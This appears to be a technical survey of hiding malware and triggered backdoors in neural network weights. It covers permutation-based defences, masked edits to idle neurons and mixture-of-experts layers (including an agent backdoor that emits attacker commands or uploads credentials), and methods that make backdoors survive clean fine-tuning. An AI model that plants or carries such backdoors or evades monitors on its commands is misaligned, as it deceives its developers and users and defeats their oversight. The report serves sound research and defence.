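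The proof turns a known hard puzzle into a question about reordering weights. The puzzle has a list of yes-or-no variables and a set of clauses, each containing three items that are variables or their opposites. A solution makes exactly one item in every clause true. The model is linear and has one weight per variable, with k weights equal to +1 and the rest −1. Reordering the weights chooses which k variables are true. Each clause becomes an input with 1 for a variable, −1 for the opposite of a variable and 0 elsewhere, so a true item adds 1 to the output and a false item subtracts 1. The output is −1 if and only if exactly one item is true. Some reordering therefore gives −1 on every input if and only if the puzzle has a solution with k true variables, so trying each k solves the puzzle.

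Guo and colleagues conclude that detection is computationally infeasible, which is more than their theorem proves. NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast method gets every instance right, but one could still succeed on nearly all the networks that people train. The hard instances in this proof are linear models built to encode puzzles, and they do not resemble a trained ResNet50. The cryptographic proofs of undetectability establish a stronger kind of result, because they cover models generated at random by the attacker's procedure.

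The number of possible orderings is little evidence that the key is hard to find. One layer of ResNet50 has more than 10¹⁵²⁰⁰⁰ orderings, but a long list of names also has an astronomical number, and a computer can sort it almost instantly. An inspector may not even need the key, because the extra sets of batch averages would reveal the hidden network without any search.

A more practical obstacle is that honest networks also contain good reorderings, so finding one is poor evidence of tampering. In the same paper, Guo and colleagues reordered the weights of an honest network, trained only on CIFAR-100, to match as closely as possible those of a separate network trained on CIFAR-10. The reordered network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, against 92.8% for a network deliberately hidden alongside a CIFAR-100 network. An inspector would need a threshold within that gap of about two points. A standard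 matching algorithm found the reordering, so finding a good one can be easy in practice, at least for someone who already has a network trained on the second task.

### Rounding, noise and reordering

A defender can damage a stored file without knowing whether it exists. Rounding the weights (quantisation) works well against the simplest storage, since converting them from 32 bits to 16 discards most of the low-order bits that held the data. It should do much less to data stored in the signs, because rounding rarely changes a sign. There is less evidence that it works against MaleficNet. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) note in *NeuPerm* that MaleficNet's inventors named quantisation as a possible remedy but did not show that it works.

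Random noise also destroys files stored directly in the low-order bits of the weights, but Gilkarov and Dubin found no noise level that removed a file hidden by MaleficNet and left the model usable. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 lowered the accuracy of four image classifiers by less than 0.1 percentage points and did not weaken the hidden signal. A standard deviation of 0.001 cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.8% to 48.8%. Removing the file took a standard deviation of 0.1, which reduced all four classifiers to chance accuracy.

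Reordering neurons is a much better defence. Swapping the two middle neurons in the six-weight network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the weights to new places in the file without changing any output. A program that looks for the hidden data in the old places then gets nonsense. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues proposed this defence in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (2025), at about the same time as Gilkarov and Dubin.

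Gilkarov and Dubin's version changed the accuracy of the four classifiers by at most 0.002 points. It also pushed MaleficNet's signal-to-noise ratio below zero for every file they tried, and recovering a file requires a ratio of at least 1. But it moved only about 60% of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, so an attacker could use the rest.

Wood and Stringer showed in 2026 that this gap can leave hidden files intact. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Gilkarov and Dubin's method never removed a file from the *embeddings*, the table that turns each token into numbers. It removed MaleficNet files from the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, in 77% of trials. The shuffled part of each attention layer has only four blocks, and a random shuffle often leaves some of them in place. Wood and Stringer's method applies one reordering consistently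 through the whole model, including the embeddings, and allows only shuffles that leave nothing in its original position. It removed the file in every trial, for every storage method they tested.

Reordering changed the models' predictions only slightly. With exact arithmetic it would not change them at all, but computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different sums. In TinyLlama the mean KL divergence from the original predictions was at most 0.0006, compared with 0.0021 for a mild 8-bit quantisation. In the larger Mistral-7B it reached 0.0019, slightly more than the 0.0010 for the same quantisation. When Wood and Stringer ran TinyLlama with 32-bit arithmetic, the difference almost vanished.

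They also tested the defence on their own storage method, which puts the data in the order itself. A layer with n distinct neurons has n! possible orders, enough to encode

log₂(n!) bits

or about 43,000 bits for 4,096 neurons. All the layers of Mistral-7B together hold 714 kilobytes, a tiny amount for a model with 7 billion weights, but the method changes none of their values. Wood and Stringer filled that space with an animated picture, recovered it perfectly and then destroyed it with a fresh shuffle. They expect pruning or quantisation to destroy such a file as well.

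The defender needs a version of the tool for each model design and has to shuffle the weights before running any code that came with them. An attacker might also try to undo the shuffle. *Find the Lady*, by De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, describes a way to put shuffled neurons back in their original order, developed for checking ownership marks in networks. If the attacker's extraction program on the victim's machine could do the same, it might recover a file stored in the values of the weights. It could not recover a file stored in the order of the neurons unless it already had that order, which would mean it already had the file.

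Reordering does not defend against Song and colleagues' fourth method, because the stolen data is in the model's answers, and shuffling doesn't change them.

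## Experiments that write triggered behaviour into idle neurons and experts

A triggered behaviour, unlike a stored file, has to come from the model's own calculations, so the attacker needs weights that barely affect the output on ordinary inputs but can change it when the trigger is present. Researchers have found such weights in image classifiers, mixture-of-experts models and the models that run agents.

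### The masked objective

One training problem describes the common idea. Let θ be the weights of a finished model, and let m be a list with a 1 for every idle weight and a 0 for every other weight. The attacker looks for changes Δ that minimise

L_ordinary(θ + m ⊙ Δ) + λ L_hidden(θ + m ⊙ Δ)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position, so a weight with a 0 in the mask m keeps its value. L_ordinary measures errors on ordinary data, or how far the outputs on that data have moved from the original model's. L_hidden measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's output on triggered inputs, and λ sets how much L_hidden counts.

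In the six-weight network from the start of the report, suppose only v₂ can change, and the attacker wants an output of 102 on the trigger (3, 1), where the untouched network gives 2. The second neuron outputs 2 on the trigger, so with λ at 1 the gradient on v₂ is −100 × 2 = −200. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step raises v₂ from 0 to 10. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and v₂ settles at 50. The network's outputs on ordinary inputs never change, because the second neuron outputs zero on them. If v₁ could change too, the same first step would raise it from 0.5 to 20.5, and the output for the ordinary input (1, 3) would jump from 2 to 82.

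The mask alone does not protect clean test scores. If the attacker also changes w₂₂ from −1 to 1, the second neuron outputs 4 on the input (1, 3), and with v₂ at 50 the network outputs 202. Rewriting a neuron can therefore do a lot of damage even if removing it would do none. L_ordinary penalises such edits, but only on the ordinary data the attacker has collected.

### Hand-edited image classifiers

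Some early experiments set the weights directly instead of training them. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, switched off neurons in trained image classifiers one at a time, using about 100 images to find neurons that could be removed without reducing accuracy. From these, they picked the neurons that responded most differently to ordinary and triggered images. They changed the incoming weights to increase that difference, then connected the neurons to the class the attacker wanted. In convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across an image, they replaced a few detectors with ones that matched the trigger.

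Hong and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces of public figures. The networks gave triggered images the chosen label at least 96% of the time, and their accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points. A digit classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 94% or 95%, depending on the trigger, while a face recogniser's rose from 98% to 99%. For the deeper networks, they also tailored the trigger to the network, so those success rates depend on the trigger as well as the edit. The attacker needed only 50 to 250 images and no access to the training data.

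For their detectors, Hong and colleagues preferred neurons that are active on ordinary images but have little influence on the final answer. They avoided neurons that stay inactive on ordinary images, because a defender who prunes the network may well delete those. In the last layers, they also adjusted the neurons' constant terms so that the edited neurons output roughly zero on ordinary images. This is meant to leave fine-tuning with no gradient to undo the edit.

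*Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who knows a network's design but not its weights, and who tampers with a model already in use. The attacker replaces a narrow strip of the network with a ready-made one that responds strongly to the trigger. According to Qi and colleagues, this can put a backdoor into any model of a given design, whatever its weights. Because the attacker hasn't seen the weights, they can't pick out idle neurons, so the attack relies on the strip being narrow enough for the network to do without, whether or not it was idle.

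### Rarely selected experts

In *BADMOE*, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to whole experts in three language models, Mixtral-8x7B, OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B. They ran 200 ordinary examples of a task through each model and ranked the experts in one layer by how often the router selected them. Starting from the least used, they looked for a pair of experts and a two-token phrase that would make the router select both. They then fine-tuned the model on data in which 1% of the examples contained the phrase and the attacker's answer. Fine-tuning could change the two experts and small add-on weights in the attention layers, while the router and all the other experts stayed fixed.

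The design rests on a simple bound. If the router's choices and the layer's input stay the same, then

change in the layer's output ≤ r × c

where r is the total weight the router gives the edited experts and c is the largest change in either expert's output. When r is close to zero, even a drastic edit does little. In OLMoE, the two experts supplied 0.5% of the layer's output on ordinary prompts and 4.2% on triggered ones. But in Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer, they supplied 24% on ordinary prompts and 27% on triggered ones. Two experts out of eight would supply 25% if all contributed equally, so these two were hardly idle.

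The attack nevertheless worked on both models. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, short (SST-2) | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Film reviews, long (IMDB) | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| News topics | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Emotions in tweets | 61.6 | 76.3 | 92.6 |
| Insulting the user | 97.8 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
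| Refusing a request | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

The results on tweets were weaker and less consistent, with a standard deviation between runs of 18 points on Mixtral and 20 on OLMoE. On the four classification tasks, clean accuracy was within 0.8 points of that of models fine-tuned the same way without poisoned examples, except for OLMoE on short film reviews, where the clean models varied too much between runs for the comparison to be of much use.

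Wang and colleagues also tested the backdoored models on tasks unrelated to the attack. On four groups of exam questions, the backdoored OLMoE scored between 0.3 and 0.9 points lower than the clean version. It solved 22 of 164 programming problems, against 24 for the clean version. Accuracy at sorting product reviews fell by 2.8 points in OLMoE and rose by 2.5 points in Mixtral. Of 2,464 ordinary inputs, including text in 15 languages, computer code and long documents, only one triggered the insult, and only in DeepSeek-MoE.

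Because the attention layers changed too, the backdoor might not have depended on the chosen experts. To test this, Wang and colleagues restored the two experts' original weights. The attack then failed on all 200 triggered inputs in every model. Restoring two other experts instead left between 196 and 199 successes out of 200. The edited experts were therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the insult never appeared when the researchers forced ordinary inputs through them.

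The evidence suggests that the attack does not depend on using rarely used experts. The researchers repeated it with experts from other parts of the usage ranking and with random ones. On news topics, Mixtral's most used experts gave a success rate of 100%, against 99.6% for its least used. For insults, the least used experts did best in both models tested, with 98% against 85% for the most used in Mixtral and 99.5% against 95% in OLMoE. Clean scores were much the same whichever experts contained the backdoor. In another trial, the chosen experts were rarely used on the target task but were the two most used in their layer when the model summarised conversations. The quality of the summaries did not fall, and the attack succeeded on 499 of 500 triggered inputs.

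Good clean scores after a masked edit are therefore weak evidence that the edited weights were idle. Fine-tuning on mostly ordinary examples may preserve clean behaviour even in experts that are heavily used. *BADMOE* also tested BadEdit, a more direct method, adapted to edit every expert in one layer. On Mixtral it did much more harm, lowering clean accuracy on the four classification tasks to between 32% and 52%. On DeepSeek-MoE it mostly preserved accuracy, but the attack succeeded on at most 58% of triggered inputs.

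*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took nearly the opposite approach with an attack called BadSwitch, which selects the experts whose gradients differ most between ordinary and triggered examples, then restricts triggered inputs to those experts. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of up to 100%. The method needs a router that treats triggered inputs differently, which someone who supplies only a weights file cannot arrange on the user's machine. When Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version with ordinary routing, it succeeded on no more than 16% of triggered inputs on any task. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the need for special routing comes from Zhao and colleagues' design.

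### Seven neurons in an agent

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published Lazarus, which fits the masked objective more closely than the earlier attacks. It rewrites only dormant neurons in the last feed-forward layer of a finished model. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea autonomously in February 2026.

Each neuron in that layer has three sets of weights. Two determine how strongly it activates, and the third determines which tokens it makes more likely. Lazarus uses one neuron for each token of the attacker's command. The first neuron activates when the trigger is present and produces the first token. The second activates when both the trigger and that token are present, and so on until the command is complete. A short command needs only a few neurons, and because they are in the last layer, they affect the choice of the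 next token almost directly.

Zeng and colleagues first calculated the new weights directly from recorded agent sessions, without training. The drawback is that large output weights also amplify any faint activation on ordinary inputs. In one test on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, this version changed ordinary predictions by a mean KL divergence of 2.82, a very large shift. Training the same neurons briefly reduced it to 0.0022. The training minimised

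E_command + λ₁ D + λ₂ A + λ₃ F

E_command is the error in producing the command on triggered inputs, and it corresponds to L_hidden. The other three terms limit side effects:

- D is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions on ordinary text. It is the term that most directly protects benchmark scores.
- A is the average squared activation of the rewritten neurons on ordinary text. Keeping it low gives them less chance to disturb a prediction.
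- F penalises the model for making the command more likely after misleading cues, such as the marker that ends a passage of reasoning. It has little to do with average scores, but it helps prevent the command from appearing without the trigger.

Starting training from the direct calculation helped but was not necessary. When training started from the neurons' original weights instead, the attack still succeeded in 78% to 98% of triggered sessions on new tasks, depending on the model and the kind of trigger.

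Zeng and colleagues also proved a bound on the side effects. Suppose that switching off the chosen neurons changes ordinary predictions by a mean KL divergence of at most κ. If the model's internal states on triggered inputs are separable from those on a given set of ordinary inputs, and some technical conditions hold, then an edit exists that produces the command and changes ordinary predictions by an average total variation distance of at most

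√(κ/2) + ε

where the attacker can make ε as small as desired. With κ at 0.001, the first part is about 0.022, meaning that on average no more than about 2.2% of the probability moves from some tokens to others. The bound says nothing about ordinary inputs outside the set.

To check whether separating triggered from ordinary inputs was plausible, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the states that enter the last layer. The classifiers were more than 96% accurate in all three models, which supports the assumption but falls short of the complete separation that the theorem requires. When the trigger was a string that occurred naturally during a session, classifiers also did better than chance on text cut off before the trigger appeared. The rewritten neurons might therefore respond to the kind of task as well as the trigger.

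### Success on new sessions

The table shows results for triggers that appeared while the agent was working.

| Model | Neurons | Examples used in training | Attack success | Mean KL divergence on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

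The command never appeared in the 2,169 ordinary test sessions for Nemotron or the 2,538 for Qwen. By the 3/n rule, the true rate on similar inputs could still be as high as about 0.14% for Nemotron and 0.12% for Qwen.

The attack used more data than the 23 training examples, seven triggered and 16 ordinary. Zeng and colleagues had already chosen the neurons using a much larger collection, and they kept a full-sized validation set for choosing the training settings. Training on more examples mostly reduced side effects in Nemotron and mostly raised the success rate in Qwen.

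Qwen's lower success rate may be largely due to unfamiliar sessions in its final test. On validation data that resembled the training data, the edit trained on 2,393 examples succeeded 98.2% of the time. The final test added tasks, instructions and an agent program that were not in the training data, and success fell to 83.7%. Nemotron's test used only one agent program, so the difference between the models doesn't show that larger models resist the attack better.

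Each agent program also has its own command format. In a separate experiment on Qwen, the researchers edited 60 neurons and trained them on 15 formats at once. The model produced the complete command correctly in 75% of triggered sessions with one familiar program, 26% with another and 40% with a program whose format was new. Of the 96 failures with the second familiar program, 88 had every token of the command right but an error in the surrounding format.

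### Benchmark scores before and after

Zeng and colleagues also tested the original Qwen model and two edited versions on tasks without triggers. One edited version responded to a phrase in the user's request, and the other to a string that appeared during the session. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, with 30 problems each year. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of tasks that an agent carries out on a command line. All scores are percentages.

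| Test | Original | Trigger in request | Trigger during session |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 61.7 | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| AIME 2025, any of eight attempts | 76.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2026, one attempt | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| AIME 2026, any of eight attempts | 83.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

On Terminal-Bench, the number of solved tasks fell from 41 to 37 out of 88. With one attempt per task, a score near 46% has a standard error of about five points, so chance could easily explain the difference. On AIME, where a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is correct, each problem is worth 3.3 points.

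Still, scores were lower than the original model's in nine of the ten comparisons and level in the other. The comparisons aren't independent, since they share one set of original scores, but the pattern is compatible with a small loss of ability. A buyer would struggle to notice it, especially without scores for the original model from the same test set-up.

### Recorded text and live use

Most of the success rates for Lazarus come from recorded sessions. The researchers gave the edited model the text of a session up to the trigger, then checked whether it ranked the right token first at every step of the command, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time. An agent in live use writes its own text, so it may reach a state that no recording contains or write something else before the command.

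The experiments tested free generation only on Nemotron, not on Qwen or the third model, Gemma-4-31B-it. Each test started from recorded text and allowed at most two replies. The attack succeeded in 98.9% of sessions when the trigger was in the request and 98.7% when it appeared during the session, close to the results on recorded text. But with the second kind of trigger, the command also appeared in 0.14% of ordinary sessions, or about three out of 2,169, so the finding of no leakage did not fully hold for generated text. The commands were harmless stand-ins, so the results do not show how often a complete attack would get past the protections on a real machine.

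### Insertion during training and later editing

All of these experiments edit a finished model. Someone who controls the original training could make the same edit just before release, so the success rates and clean scores also show what such an attacker could achieve. The experiments don't show that ordinary training on poisoned data would put a backdoor in the same few neurons, or how long the edit would last if training continued. The backdoors in Hong and colleagues' classifiers and Wang and colleagues' Mixtral model largely survived a short round of further training on clean data, but Hong and colleagues expect long enough training to remove any backdoor.

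Unlike someone editing a finished model, a trainer could reserve some neurons from the beginning and let the rest of the network learn to work without them. This might reduce accuracy less than taking over neurons after training, though none of these experiments tested it. Measurements of dormancy in a finished model are little help in choosing neurons early in training, since a neuron that is idle at that stage may become useful later.

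Hong and colleagues compared hand-edited classifiers with classifiers trained on poisoned images. In seven of 13 combinations of network, data and trigger, the edited classifier was one to three points less accurate on clean images. It was equally accurate in four and more accurate in two. On small photographs, editing worked every time with 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 altered training images for similar success. These results come from small image classifiers and may not hold for language models.

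Claims about how little an edit changed a model are harder to extend to backdoors planted during original training. Zeng and colleagues could compare Lazarus with the exact model it came from. A model backdoored from the start has no earlier clean version, so researchers have to train a separate clean model for comparison, as Wang and colleagues did for fine-tuning. Two clean training runs can also produce different scores, which makes it harder to attribute a small loss of accuracy to the backdoor.

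## Experiments on survival through further training

Developers often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data before using it, so a backdoor that disappears during fine-tuning may never reach a user. In the three-weight model, clean training did not change the backdoor because the trigger's input was always zero, but in real networks researchers have measured everything from complete survival to complete loss.

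### How one clean training step changes a backdoor

Let L_b be the model's loss on triggered inputs when the attacker's output counts as the correct answer. It is low when the backdoor works well. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss, and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. One step of clean training changes the weights by −αg_c, where α is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient times the change in the weights, so

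change in L_b ≈ g_b · (−αg_c) = −α(g_b · g_c)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use this rule to study why some backdoors survive fine-tuning.

A model with two weights might have a backdoor gradient of (0, 4) and a learning rate of 0.01. If the clean gradient is (3, 0), the dot product of the two gradients is zero, and a clean training step does not change the backdoor loss. If the clean gradient is (3, −1), the dot product is −4, and the step weakens the backdoor by raising its loss by 0.04. If the clean gradient is (3, 1), the dot product is 4, and the step strengthens the backdoor by lowering its loss by 0.04.

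An attacker therefore has two ways to make a backdoor last. With *separation*, the backdoor depends on weights that clean training hardly changes, which keeps the product near zero. With *alignment*, the backdoor and clean training share weights, but their gradients point in similar directions.

The rule covers one small step, and both gradients change over thousands of steps. It also leaves out curvature. When a backdoor works almost perfectly, g_b is close to zero, and the next term in the approximation can matter more:

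½α² × |g_c|² × (curvature of L_b along g_c)

A backdoor in a flat region of the loss, where this curvature is small, can tolerate larger changes to the weights.

### Separation in federated learning

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) applied separation to federated learning, where honest participants keep training the model after the attacker has left. The attacker finds the weights that changed most in the server's last combined update and leaves them out of the poisoned update. This works if honest participants mostly change the same weights in later rounds.

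The main experiment used a small next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments, with triggers that made it complete ordinary phrases with insults. Attack accuracy stayed above 50% for 67 rounds after the attacker stopped, compared with 11 rounds without the restriction. The unrestricted backdoor was gone after 24 rounds, while traces of the restricted one lasted more than 170. Across ten text and image tasks, the restriction made most backdoors last two to five times as long.

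Common triggers benefited most. With a three-word phrase, the time above 50% rose from 78 rounds to 123, and with a single common word, from 32 to 122. Honest participants often use common words, so their updates keep changing the weights an unrestricted attack would rely on.

Neurotoxin's restriction helped as long as it ruled out only a small share of the weights, such as the busiest 1%. The attacker could still change the other 99%, and ordinary inputs presumably use many of those, so the paper doesn't show that the backdoor was in unused parameters. Also, 67 rounds isn't very long when training lasts up to 2,200.

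A server can also shorten the backdoor's lifespan by adding a little random noise to every weight. In one test, this cut Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, and the unrestricted attack's from 17 to 13. To first order, noise is as likely to help the backdoor as to harm it, so the average damage comes from the curvature of the backdoor's loss. But noise also changes the weights that the attacker chose because honest updates barely change them. Another defence keeps only the largest changes in each round, which are in the weights Neurotoxin avoids. It weakened the attack on the Reddit model but didn't stop it.

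Avoiding the weights that change most can make a backdoor disappear sooner. In *SDBA*, Choe, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this approach separately on two sets of weights in a similar text model. In the weights that process the current word, the backdoor lasted longest when the attacker avoided the 80% that changed most. In the weights that carry information forward from earlier words, it lasted longest with no restriction. One likely reason is that the least-changed weights in the second set could not store the backdoor well enough by themselves.

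### Sparse Backdoor under fine-tuning

The Sparse Backdoor attack, which Choudhary and colleagues hide along a secret direction in a classifier's final layers, is a different test of separation. The defender fine-tuned only those layers, for 20 passes over 390 to 730 clean images. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column shows how often the same trigger produced the target class in the network before it was tampered with.

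| Images | Network | Before | After 20 passes | Untampered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 99.5 | above 99 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5 | 40.3 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 99.6 | above 99 | 18.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 75.5 | 71.1 | 28.6 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 80.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 95.5 | 63.6 | 0.4 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 75.0 | 4.9 | 11.6 |
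| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 60.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 70.8 | 56.2 | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning removed essentially the whole backdoor in two settings, ResNet-18 on house numbers and ConvNet on traffic signs. With ConvNet, the backdoor's success rate ended below the rate for the untampered network. In two other settings, the success rate was still above 99%.

The rule explains why the attack might survive. In the final layer, the gradient on the weights wⱼ for class j is eⱼx, where x is the list of features and eⱼ is the error in that class's score. A training step therefore moves those weights along the secret direction s by

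−αeⱼ(x · s)

If clean features have no component along s, this is zero, as in the three-weight model. Choudhary and colleagues make that assumption when they prove that the trigger's signal gets through the network, but they argue that small departures from it do little harm.

In practice the separation was incomplete. The noise in the attack barely affected accuracy, so most of the smaller networks' accuracy loss must have come from clean features that had a component along s. Fine-tuning can reduce the planted weights as it corrects the resulting errors. It can also weaken the attack without changing those weights, by raising the scores of other classes.

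The loss of clean accuracy did not reliably predict whether a backdoor survived. ConvNet lost about six percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and kept its backdoor, while the Vision Transformer lost less than half a point on traffic signs and its attack success fell by almost 15 points. Initial strength may partly explain this, since the only two backdoors that started above 99% attack success both stayed there, and no others did.

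Clean accuracy also recovered long before the backdoor disappeared. One pass of fine-tuning raised ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%. A developer who saw that improvement might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

### Choosing a trigger that clean training reinforces

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, pursue alignment with an attack called P-Trojan. The attacker searches for trigger tokens that make the backdoor gradient resemble the clean one, then trains the model on poisoned data with that trigger. The measure of resemblance is *cosine similarity*:

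similarity = (g_b · g_c) / (|g_b| |g_c|)

It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

The backdoor made small language models refuse to classify film reviews. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, an ordinary trigger of rare tokens had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean reviews. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and still worked every time after the same fine-tuning.

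The next table compares four attacks on three models. Each entry gives the success rate, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning on clean film reviews. BadEdit changes the weights directly, and the other three use poisoned training data.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-token trigger | 100 → 70 | 46 → 0 | 87 → 4 |
| Trigger chosen for low backdoor loss | 100 → 91 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 77 |
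| BadEdit | 69 → 48 | 53 → 54 | 49 → 53 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

P-Trojan remained at 99% or 100% after further training on mathematics and programming, mixed with clean film reviews. The trigger optimised for low backdoor loss fell to between 15% and 29%. This suggests that a backdoor's survival depends on how its trigger is optimised.

The gradient evidence is harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so clean training should strengthen the backdoor under the first-order rule, yet nearly a third of the attacks stopped working. Possible explanations are that Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the final layer's internal representations instead of the weights, and that gradients can change direction during training.

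They also prove a bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning:

L_b after ≤ L_b before + ½βΔ² − vGΔ × similarity

Here Δ is an upper limit on the total change in the weights, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, and β and v are positive constants. Greater similarity lowers the bound. But even with perfect similarity, the bound rules out a rise in the loss only if Δ is at most 2vG/β. The squared term dominates when the weights change a lot.

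Accuracy on clean inputs also sometimes fell. After the fine-tuning, the backdoored 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a clean model trained the same way. A developer who had a clean model for comparison would probably notice the difference. Cui and colleagues also tried a detector that examines the model's internal activity. It caught 99% of triggered inputs but wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

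In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) combine alignment with a search for flat regions of the loss in models that match images to text. They report attack success rates above 99.9% under 19 defences. They also claim to prove that the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions as long as the weights stay within a limited region. From this they derive an upper bound on the attack success rate that never rises. This bound doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives, because the actual success rate could still fall to zero.

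### Agents under supervised and reinforcement training

Zhan and colleagues tested agents that repair software. The trigger, a comment in a program file, made the agent upload a file of credentials. The developer then trained the model further, first with *supervised fine-tuning* on records of successful repairs and then with *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. None of this training data contained the trigger.

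The ordinary backdoor worked in all 100 triggered tests before fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues compared it with PersistBD, in which the attacker trains the backdoored model further before release. This extra training aims to lower the backdoor loss, bring the clean gradient closer to the backdoor gradient, and preserve normal behaviour. The attacker estimates the clean gradient from separate data, without seeing the developer's data.

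| Model size | Backdoor | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | PersistBD | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | PersistBD | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | PersistBD | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor but never all of it. To find out what helped a backdoor survive, Zhan and colleagues built variants of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed mainly in strength or mainly in alignment. Among variants with similar alignment, the weakest backdoors succeeded 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants with similar strength, better alignment also generally improved survival, though less consistently.

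They also removed parts of PersistBD's training. Without the strength term, the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning fell to 5%. Without the alignment term, it fell to zero, but this version was already uploading credentials on 99% of clean inputs before fine-tuning. Ordinary training examples directly contradict backdoor behavior that occurs without the trigger, so the drop to zero doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

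PersistBD changed the measured alignment from negative to positive in all three models, but many of the attacks still stopped working. The first-order rule describes the model at the start of training, and 3,000 updates can move it far from that point.

The results may also depend heavily on the choice of data. With an earlier split, in which some training and test data overlapped, the ordinary backdoor retained 40% success in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest, instead of 20% and 8%. Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their agents under that split, where it retained 52%, compared with 80% for PersistBD and 100% for the two together.

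The changes shown in the table during reinforcement learning are too small to interpret with 100 tests each. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in a session, the success rate rose from 6% to 12% in one case and from 34% to 42% in another. These increases could also be due to chance. A rise from 51% to 70% under the earlier data split is harder to attribute to chance.

Reinforcement learning had much less opportunity to change the model, however. It used 150 updates, compared with 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning, and a learning rate 100 times lower. The number of updates multiplied by the learning rate, a crude measure of how far the weights could move, was at least 2,000 times smaller for reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore can't show that reinforcement learning preserves backdoors better than supervised fine-tuning of similar intensity.

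Standard tests might well have caught some of these models before release. Inserting the backdoor cut the number of software repairs the 30-billion-parameter model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. The 7-billion-parameter PersistBD model also attempted the upload in 5% of clean tests, which a monitor on the agent's commands could have detected.

### *Sleeper Agents* and later evidence

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), made the persistence of backdoors widely known. According to Zhan and colleagues, the paper's models inserted security flaws into code when a trigger was present, and continued to do so after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies. In one configuration the behaviour became slightly more common, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be due to noise or a more capable model. Summarising the wider finding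 in February 2026, Microsoft wrote that several kinds of safety training had failed to remove the backdoors.

Later studies confirm that a backdoor can survive training that isn't aimed at removing it. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors in agents can persist in this way. They cite a similar result from *Malice in Agentland*, where reinforcement learning improved performance on ordinary tasks but left attack success almost unchanged. Zeng and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which backdoors planted during an agent's original training survived later clean training.

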